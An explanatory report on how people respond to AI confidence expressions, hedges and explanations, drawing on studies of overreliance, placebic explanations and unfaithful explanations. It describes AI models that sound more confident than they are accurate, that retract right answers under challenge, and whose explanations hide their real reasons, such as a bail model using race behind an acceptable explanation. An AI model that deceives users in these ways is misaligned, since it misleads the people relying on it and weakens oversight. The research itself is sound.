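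Matching the wording did not improve the participants' answers to the exam questions. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better answer to give. Eric is in a better position because he can go to the clinic if a diagnosis seems doubtful.

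Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give bad reasons for doubt. One exam question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but when prompted to express low confidence, it added that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knew no physics could have mistaken this for a real complication.

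### What hedges do to reliance

People respond strongly to hedging phrases, though not always consistently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) recorded how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those introduced by "I'm sure it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the difference between near-synonyms may be chance.

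Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on a task closer to Eric's. They gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had lightly edited from those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right. One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

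| Group | People | Agreement with the AI | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |

People who did not see the AI's answer gave the same answer 58.4% of the time (first row). First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but the changes were not statistically significant.

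In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the questions the AI got right and wrong. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who never saw hedges were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for those without AI. People who saw impersonal hedges on other answers did about the same (32.8%), while those who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time. When the wrong answer did include a hedge, people were right 48.0% of the time if it was impersonal and 52.0% if it was in the first person. So impersonal hedges made people more careful with the hedged answers, while first-person hedges seem to have made them more careful with the other answers too.

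Participants' comments fit this reading. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

When the AI was right, however, a first-person hedge reduced correct final answers from 92.2% to 89.2%, and an impersonal one reduced them from 94.8% to 83.1%. A randomly placed first-person hedge therefore gains 8.4 points on wrong answers and loses 3 on right ones, so it helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For an impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. These are rough calculations from uncertain estimates, but they show that the overall benefit depended heavily on the AI being wrong half the time. A more accurate system would need to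 hedge mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

The main danger of the unhedged answers was that people searched the internet less. Almost 93% of those without AI did their own search, compared with about 19% of those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. People in the first-person group reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance. Its *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and asks designers to test them with actual users. In a different setting, hedging can increase reliance. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The researchers expected that showing a range, from a bad week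 to a good one, would reduce trust by making the tool's error visible, but the range increased it. Hedged wording also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. One possible reason, which wouldn't apply to a yes-or-no medical answer, is that a range prepares drivers for a bad week, whereas a single figure makes the same week look like a mistake.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much it matters whether expressed confidence fits the answer, which Kim and colleagues could not show because their hedges were random. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On some puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence when it was right or low confidence when it was wrong, and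 on others this was reversed.

The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the advice was correct, but by only 2 points when it did not, because people accepted confident errors and rejected correct advice that came with low confidence. Participants hardly noticed the difference, rating the usefulness of the advice at 2.21 on a four-point scale when the label fitted and 2.09 when it did not. The level of confidence affected their ratings more, with averages of 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

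### Confidence that observers supply themselves

People also attribute confidence to machines that have expressed none. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied this in seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants had to spot a faint striped pattern hidden in one of two noisy images. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed in each choice. Neither agent said anything, and the same statistical rules determined the accuracy and response times of both, so their behaviour gave participants no reason to rate them differently.

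Participants nevertheless consistently rated the machine as more confident. Colombatto and Fleming found the same bias when they described the machine as a computer algorithm instead of a robot, and when the task was a general knowledge quiz. The bias was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions, where judgements are more subjective. In the last experiment, they manipulated what participants believed about the agents' abilities and found that these beliefs helped cause the bias. People apparently assume that a machine is good at such tasks and infer that it is sure of its answers.

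People can see an adviser as confident without trusting the advice, since they may know that the adviser is wrong. But the experiments suggest that if people already assume machines are confident, a chatbot that gives an answer without a hedge will seem more certain than a person who does the same. The first three experiments used robots and algorithms that picked images, so the size of the effect may differ for a chatbot that writes paragraphs.

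*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), which Colombatto also worked on, examined how people use written advice. Participants who chose to use AI advice gave more detailed responses, probably because the AI's text was long, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

### Why chatbots tend to sound sure

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and the developers then adjust the model to make responses of that kind more likely. This can favour confident wording if the people choosing cannot tell which response is correct. Someone who compares "The pain is a strained muscle" with "It may be a strained muscle, but I can't rule out heart trouble" may find the first more helpful. If enough people make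 such choices, the model learns to leave out the doubt.

Steyvers and colleagues propose this as one hypothesis for why models with fairly well-calibrated internal confidence write explanations that do not reflect it. They cite evidence that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, which in their own experiments also raised readers' confidence without improving their judgement. The experiments on hedging add some indirect support, since Fregosi and colleagues' participants found high-confidence advice more useful, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less inclined to use a system that wrote "I'm not sure". None of these researchers trained a model on such preferences, so they show that the incentive exists but not how much it contributes to the mismatch.

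Steyvers and colleagues also suggest a cause unrelated to approval. A language model writes its answer first and then continues with text that is probable given that answer. An explanation supporting the answer is a more natural continuation than one undermining it, so the prose may become assertive even if the model gave the answer a probability of only 46%. They compare this to people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. If they are right, changing the training preferences would not be enough, and a chatbot might have to estimate its confidence before it starts to explain.

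Measuring how well a chatbot's wording matches its accuracy requires converting phrases into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a language model write 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and asked people to annotate such sentences.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* that AI models can be overconfident in their first answers and then doubt them too much when challenged. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore get a retraction even if the answer was right. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon study in which people could adjust their confidence after doing badly, while chatbots often became more overconfident. One chatbot, Gemini,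 did worst but rated its own performance highest.

Researchers still considered the problem unsolved in 2026. Colombatto and Fleming write that current models sometimes express confidence that does not match their accuracy, and that some become more confident as tasks get harder, whereas people usually become less confident. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), who study interacting AI agents, note in their report *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a system can sound confident whether or not it has demonstrated competence. They suggest basing statements of confidence on evidence about the particular task and the system's record at it.

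Newer models are much more accurate than those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller for a chatbot that always sounds certain. If it is right 95% of the time, its confidence is only 5 percentage points too high, compared with 45 points for one that is right 55% of the time. But users still can't tell from its wording which 5% of answers are wrong.

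### After a confident mistake

Once users discover that a confident answer was wrong, their trust falls quickly and recovers slowly. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgement, then learned the truth. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

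One group saw confidence scores that were reliable throughout. Another group saw ten answers with reliable scores, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more answers with reliable scores. After the five wrong answers, the second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group. The second group also judged fewer answers correctly (78%, compared with 89%).

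Some caution was reasonable, because a third of the answers participants had seen were confidently wrong. But they stayed cautious after the scores became reliable again. The average bet was 5.4 cents up to the fortieth question and 5.3 cents after it, although participants had largely relearned when to believe the system and their judgements had improved from 86% to 90% correct over the same period.

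After a single confident error, bets fell by half a cent, which was not statistically significant. They fell by 0.8 cents after three errors and by 1.4 cents after five, but seven or nine errors did not lower them further.

A third group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets, a measure of trust, fell less than those of people who had seen confident errors, but their earnings were almost as low. Afterwards, they earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for people who had seen confident errors and 5.2 for those who had seen neither.

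Some evidence favours exaggerated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Dhuliawala and colleagues, concluded that uncalibrated confidence could make people and AI perform better together. That could happen if people give good advice too little weight and overstated confidence leads them to respond more appropriately. But Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study what happens over time, as users discover the errors.

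Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in one subject, either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions in that subject and by 0.53 cents on questions in the other. This is sensible if the same fault affects both subjects, but it could lead someone to ignore a chatbot's good medical advice because of its bad arithmetic.

The game took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. Participants also learned after every bet whether the AI was right, whereas Eric may never find out whether his muscle was strained. If he doesn't, a confident mistake would not reduce his trust.

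## Whether explanations improve judgement or only raise trust

HealthChecker can give Eric a reason for its diagnosis as well as showing how sure it is. Suppose it diagnoses a strained muscle "because the pain started after heavy lifting". Eric could use the reason to check the diagnosis, and if he has lifted nothing heavy, he would know it is based on a mistake. Or he could feel reassured that the app has a reason, and stay at home without asking whether the reason is true or rules out heart trouble. Either response can raise his trust in the app when it is right, but only checking can stop him from following it when it is wrong.

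Explanations could raise trust through their content or merely by being present, and an experiment that compares explanations with no explanations can't distinguish the two. Some researchers therefore add a third group that sees placebic explanations. These have the form of an explanation but give no information about the decision. If they raise trust as much as real explanations do, people are not responding to the content.

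### Empty reasons

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz. A researcher approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine, and a third group heard "because I'm in a rush". When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to the request alone, 93% to the empty reason and 94% to the real one. Each of these groups had about 15 people, so 93% and 94% each reflect a single refusal.

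When the researcher had 20 pages to copy, only 24% of people agreed to the request if given an empty reason, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed if given a real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that any reason can lead people to grant a small request automatically, but that they consider the reason itself when the request is larger. If the same holds for software, an empty explanation should be more persuasive for a lunch suggestion than for advice about chest pain.

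Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, had thirty people use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw how the app used the mother's details to calculate her needs, and how certain each recommendation was.

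Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group given placebic explanations and all ten in the group given real ones. Eight people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm easier to understand. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

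These numbers are small, and Eiband and colleagues did not test them for significance. If explanations made no difference, a gap as large as the one between none and four out of ten would still occur about 9% of the time. The placebic text also gave people a reason to choose the recommended salad. Its logic was circular, but it included a promise that the salad would give the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and all four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Lai and Tan's random shading of words in hotel reviews is cleaner evidence, because it included no promise and still raised agreement with the program.

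### When people can judge the answer themselves

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found no such rise in trust. The 286 participants who remained after exclusions played social media moderators. Each sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted the same tweets again with the help of a classifier, believing they were a different but similar set. The repetition let the researchers see when the classifier's label had changed someone's mind.

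The three classifiers had accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The researchers made the worst one by training the best one on reversed labels. Each classifier came in three versions. One highlighted the four words that had most influenced the label, one highlighted four random words, and one highlighted nothing. The last column of the table shows how often people switched to the classifier's answer when they had been right and it was wrong.

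| Classifier accuracy | Highlighting | Trust (1 to 5) | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential words | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Influential words | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Influential words | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

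Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Participants trusted every version of a better classifier more than every version of a worse one, and no explanation raised trust in any of them. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust in the best classifier, while only random highlighting lowered trust in the middle one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect humanlike reasons, whereas a classifier relies on statistical associations that can look strange. Highlighting can therefore reduce a moderator's trust even when they agree with the label, because it reveals an odd reason for it.

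People reported trusting the best classifier most when it highlighted no words, but they were most likely to follow its errors when it highlighted the influential words. Papenmeier and colleagues, citing Langer, suggest that people answer a questionnaire attentively but follow a label without much thought. However, the classifier was so accurate that each person saw at most about one wrong label, and each group had around 32 people, so the rates of 36% and 6% for following errors represent roughly a dozen people and two. The researchers consider this measure too variable to rely on without further testing.

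Other studies found a rise in trust partly because their participants couldn't judge the answer. People can decide for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, so they noticed that the worst classifier was nearly always wrong, whatever it highlighted. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), by contrast, deliberately combined an unreliable system with a task that people can hardly assess, since they can't tell from a meal plan whether the mother will lose weight. Its 162 participants rated their trust significantly higher when they saw potentially misleading explanations than when they saw the predictions alone.

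By contrast, many people have opinions about pop songs. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs were winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to keep their own intuitive choices, and plausible but bogus explanations made them less likely to follow the AI.

The kind of explanation also matters, because highlighted words can expose a strange reason, while fluent sentences usually give a sensible one. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 people in the United States rate how true ten health claims were, before and after seeing the verdict of a simulated AI fact-checker that was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw poor explanations, such as one about cats when the claim concerned people. A third saw the verdict with plausible arguments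 that ChatGPT had written to support it, whether it was right or wrong.

The AI's verdict alone moved more than half of people's ratings towards it. Adding a poor explanation made little difference, while plausible explanations had a larger effect on average. The AI was wrong about five claims, and most people had initially been right about three of them. The majority was still right about all three after seeing the verdict alone, but about only two after poor explanations and none after plausible ones. People were therefore responding to what the explanations said and not just to their presence, but the content persuaded them without helping them check the claims. A false argument can reassure people too, and seems to do so better than an empty reason.

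### What happens when the AI is wrong

Trust ratings can't show whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured this by counting how often people gave up their own answers. Their 283 participants read about university students' grades, credits, family backgrounds and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and could change their own. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other three also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

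| When the AI disagreed with the participant | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanations, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Text explanations, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Among people with no experience of AI, the text was about as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right (a difference of 3.4 percentage points), so it barely helped them decide which answers to accept. People with experience followed fewer wrong answers after reading the same kind of text, but they also rejected about half of the right ones. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% before participants saw the AI's prediction to 72.3% afterwards, about what the AI would have scored alone.

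The researchers designed the experiment for other questions and made these comparisons afterwards. Each participant saw only about four wrong predictions, so the figures for one subgroup are based on few decisions. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a later round with a different AI. In the first round, the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance and worked out explanations to fit. Some of the difference between formats may therefore come from the AI systems used.

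Other experiments have found similar results. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Explanations made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores. When the scores were too low, people who saw explanations followed them more closely than people who didn't. The researchers had expected explanations to make the mismatch between a good CV and a bad score easier to notice.

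In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer law school admission test questions. The AI systems in the study were about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI could do better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

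It is important that the AI and the user are equally accurate, because if the AI is far better, anything that makes the user follow it more often also raises the user's score. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, the program was far more accurate than unaided people, so even random shading could appear to improve judgement. When the two are equally accurate, agreeing with the AI indiscriminately gains nothing, so an explanation has to help the user choose between their own answer and the AI's.

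### Feeling informed and learning something

Explanations can also make people feel that they understand a system. Specialists often present a model's reasons as charts, which other people struggle to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol describe in words seven such charts, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The 128 people they recruited in August 2026 rated each chart with and without its description. On five-point scales, their perceived understanding of the model behind each chart rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the descriptions, and their trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Statistically, the increase in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust.

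Participants in the experiment did not have to answer questions about a chart, find a wrong prediction or decide whether to follow a model, so their ratings could have risen just as much if the descriptions had created a false sense of understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend testing comprehension, error detection and reliance for high-stakes uses. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with descriptions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The descriptions may have saved them time working out the chart, or many participants may have skimmed the text.

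The descriptions also contained other trust signals. The researchers told the language model to mention relevant accuracy improvements, and its description of the circuit-board chart ended with the statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Perceived understanding rose more for this chart than for any other, and trust also rose strongly. Some of that rise in trust may have been a response to the accuracy figures. A comparison group given placebic text would have helped show how much of the effect came from the explanations.

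Two experiments that included such a group also tested what people had learned. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught online workers two chess tactics through practice puzzles. When someone chose a wrong move, an assistant recommended the right one. One group saw no explanation, and another saw placebic ones such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third saw "actionable" explanations, which contain something the reader can use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

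The test score combined speed with the number of moves tried. It averaged 0.129 in the actionable group, 0.102 in the placebic group and 0.110 in the group without explanations. Only the difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so a survey alone would not have revealed the benefit. The test scores should be treated with caution because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. If one group gave up on hard puzzles more often than another, discarding those attempts would have inflated its average score.

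In a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same three researchers divided 189 people equally into groups that received placebic explanations, actionable explanations or none, as before. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their Social Security pensions to receive the most money. A placebic explanation might state that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The actionable version explained that the person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. In a test without help, people who had read actionable explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 after placebic explanations and 2.87 after none. Yet the actionable and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the assistant.

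Neither experiment found that placebic explanations satisfied people more than no explanation, although the researchers had predicted this. This is evidence against the claim that any explanation pleases people. In the chess experiment, reading the messages interrupted the game, which may have annoyed participants enough to cancel a small benefit. Both experiments asked about satisfaction, so they don't rule out an effect on trust.

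Trust and performance can rise together if an explanation has useful content. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust the settings of an imaginary machine to make soft-boiled eggs. An AI recommended settings that needed some correction. For the first three eggs, participants saw only the recommendation. For the next three, they also saw which settings to leave alone and a range for adjusting the others. They succeeded within five attempts on 29% of the first three eggs and 54% of the next three, while trust rose from 58.6 to 61.2 out of 95. Whether the explanation was a chart, a list of rules or text made no significant difference. The explanations always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

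### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose a reason why some explanations help people while others only persuade them. They argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the task. Other researchers had instead blamed overreliance on biases that people can hardly avoid.

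Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answers easier to check. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Solving a large maze takes effort, but it is quick to check whether a path already drawn runs into a wall. Explanations that made checking easier in this way reduced overreliance when the maze was hard. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was and how much money participants could earn for correct answers.

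A simplified version of the argument shows when checking is worthwhile. Let V be the value of a right answer, e the probability that the AI is wrong, S the effort of solving the task and C the effort of checking the AI's answer, all measured in the same units. Suppose that people who solve the task always get it right, and that checking always reveals an error, after which they solve the task themselves. The three choices are then worth, on average:

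- accept the AI's answer: (1 − e)V
- solve the task: V − S
- check the answer first: V − C − eS

Checking is better than accepting if C < e(V − S), and better than solving if C < (1 − e)S. The invented examples below assume an AI that is wrong one time in five, with all values in cents.

| Task and explanation | V | S | C | Accept | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, drawn path | 20 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 17.8 | Check |
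| Hard maze, long written directions | 20 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 13.8 | Accept |
| Easy maze, drawn path | 20 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 19 | 18.8 | Solve |
| Hard maze, long directions, higher pay | 50 | 6 | 5 | 40 | 44 | 43.8 | Solve |

Without an explanation, the person in the first row would accept every answer, even the wrong ones, because accepting is worth 16 cents and solving only 14. The drawn path makes checking the best choice. In the other rows the explanation changes nothing, because it takes too much effort to follow or the person does better by solving the maze.

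Users don't know how often the AI is wrong (e), so they act on their own estimate. An explanation that helps them check an answer reduces the effort of checking (C). If it only reassures them, it lowers their estimate of e instead, which makes accepting the answer look better even though the AI is no more accurate than before.

This account fits several of the other results. In the dropout experiment, participants learned that grades had counted most in the prediction, but they could not tell from this whether a student would really drop out, so checking the prediction was still nearly as hard as making it. Spillner and colleagues also found that people often barely read the explanations. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in this case,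 so participants had little to gain from reading the explanation. In general, they spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

A lower estimate of e would explain why text explanations made inexperienced participants follow so many wrong answers. The effort of checking alone doesn't explain this, because a useless explanation should leave them no worse off than before. A lower estimate would also explain why participants stayed closer to bad scores in Hunsicker and colleagues' study and accepted more wrong answers in Bansal and colleagues' study. With the health claims, a plausible argument gave readers a reason to believe the verdict but no easy way to check it.

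Judging the tweets in Papenmeier and colleagues' study was an easy task. People can judge a tweet at least as quickly as they can study its highlighted words, so an explanation can't save them much effort. The chess and pension explanations instead taught people something about the task, which made later problems easier to solve without the AI.

Outside the maze experiments, however, these researchers did not measure how much effort checking and solving took. Without those measurements, they could easily explain a disappointing result afterwards by assuming that checking took too much effort. A stronger test would measure the effort of both first and then predict which explanations will help.

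Inspecting circuit boards is close to a practical version of the maze task. The accuracy figures that GPT-5.6 Sol quoted came from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which the AI marked suspicious areas of a board with a heatmap. An inspector can check a marked area for a missing component more quickly than they can search the whole board. Inspectors found 93% of defects with heatmaps, up from 82% without them, and worked no more slowly.

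Eric has much more at stake than someone in a maze, so checking is worthwhile even if it takes a lot of effort. The app's explanation lets him easily check whether it has the right facts about him, such as the heavy lifting, but he still has to go to the clinic to find out whether those facts rule out heart trouble.

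## Explanations that do not match the system's reasons

Eric can check whether he lifted anything heavy, but not whether that affected HealthChecker's diagnosis. The app might give the same answer to every man under 40 with chest pain and then add a plausible reason. Eric would confirm that he had lifted something heavy, trust the app more, and rely on a diagnosis that didn't take his other symptoms into account.

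A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the system's output. Developers often measure fidelity instead, which is the share of cases in which an explanation, used as a rule, gives the same output as the system. An explanation can have very high fidelity and still name factors that the system did not use.

### A lender's two rules

Suppose a lender's model bases its decisions only on where applicants live. It approves everyone from the north side of a town and rejects everyone from the south side. The lender tells customers that the model approves people who earn at least £30,000. The table compares the model's decisions with this income rule for 1,000 applicants.

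| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | Decision under the income rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| North side, £30,000 or more | 475 | Approve | Approve |
| North side, less than £30,000 | 25 | Approve | Reject |
| South side, £30,000 or more | 25 | Reject | Approve |
| South side, less than £30,000 | 475 | Reject | Reject |

The income rule matches the model's decisions in 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%, but the model does not use income. The rule works only because richer people tend to live on the north side. A rejected applicant from the south side who gets a pay rise and applies again will still be rejected, although moving to the north side would have worked. The 25 southerners with good incomes have the clearest grounds for complaint, but they appear in the fidelity figure only as half of the 5% error.

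Even an explanation with perfect fidelity, meaning it matches every decision the system makes, can give the wrong reason. If every northerner earned more than £30,000 and every southerner less, the income rule would match every decision of a system that used only region. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a case where two facts always go together, and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other.

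They also work out when a misleading explanation must exist. They call an explanation acceptable if it includes the facts users want to see and leaves out those they object to. Some acceptable explanation will then have an error (1 − fidelity) of no more than:

a + 2b + c

Here a is the error of the best explanation when it may use any fact. For the lender, a is zero because a rule about neighbourhoods matches the model perfectly. The quantity b is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that avoids the forbidden facts. It is 5% because a model based on income disagrees with the lender's model in 50 cases. The quantity c is the fidelity lost by requiring an explanation of that substitute to be acceptable, and it is zero because the income rule explains the substitute exactly. The formula therefore guarantees an acceptable explanation with at least 90% fidelity, and the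 income rule achieves 95%. It is easier to hide the model's real reasons when the permitted facts predict the forbidden ones well.

### Leaving out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations would persuade people who knew the subject. In the United States, judges decide whether to release defendants on bail before trial, based on the risk that they will flee or commit another crime. The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with these decisions, and showed them a list of 37 facts from court records. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

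Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use. The model was a short set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show some students how it really worked. Of the 47 students, 41 saw either these rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

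| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and court history, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% and 10% each represent one student. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between the two groups that saw race and gender and the two that did not is much too large to be. The students' written reasons also focused on race and gender.

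The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model. They sensibly objected to a model that used race, but they wrongly assumed that the model did not use anything its explanation left out. The other six students could explore several explanations and ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. The group is too small to measure the benefit, but the result suggests that people can find the problem if they can choose what to ask.

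The participants were students answering a hypothetical question. A judge who used the model every day might notice a pattern in its decisions, but would see defendants one at a time, and the explanation would fit almost all of them.

### Detecting an altered explanation

People can make explanation tools show acceptable reasons for a biased model, according to earlier work reviewed in *Deceptive AI Explanations* by Schneider, Meske and Vlachos. The paper also describes why someone might give a deceptive explanation. An insurer might use health information because it predicts costs well, even though the law forbids using it, and then report the model's real decision with a false reason that leaves this information out. A bank employee who dislikes an applicant might refuse a loan, falsely claim that the model rejected it, and invent an explanation to support the claim.

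Schneider and colleagues tested people in a situation like the bank employee's. They showed 200 online participants 25 labels each from a classifier that marked film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 87% of the time. Each label came with an explanation. The researchers switched some of the labels at random and gave each switched label an explanation that supported it. They excluded 60 people who had answered too quickly or always given the same answer. On average, the remaining participants rated their agreement that the label was correct at 3.74 out of 5 for the classifier's original labels and 3.58 for the switched ones.

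The difference was statistically significant but very small, given that switching turned most correct labels into wrong ones. The explanations may have made the wrong labels convincing, or some participants may not have read the reviews carefully. Every label came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

The researchers altered explanations by removing words or distorting the weight given to each word, then trained software to detect the changes using examples labelled as honest or deceptive. They did not test the insurer's kind of deception on people. The software's accuracy was rarely above 60% for the slightest alterations, compared with 50% for guessing, but exceeded 90% for strong ones. Schneider and colleagues summarise this as more than 80% accuracy on seemingly minor deception, given enough knowledge of the domain. In this experiment,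 that knowledge came from the labelled examples, which an outsider checking a company's explanations may not have.

They also tried a method without labels. They trained 35 classifiers to imitate the suspect system's decisions, then checked whether the system's explanations differed from the classifiers' explanations more than those differed from one another. This worked only when the alterations were fairly large, because even honest classifiers that reach the same decision can give the most weight to different words.

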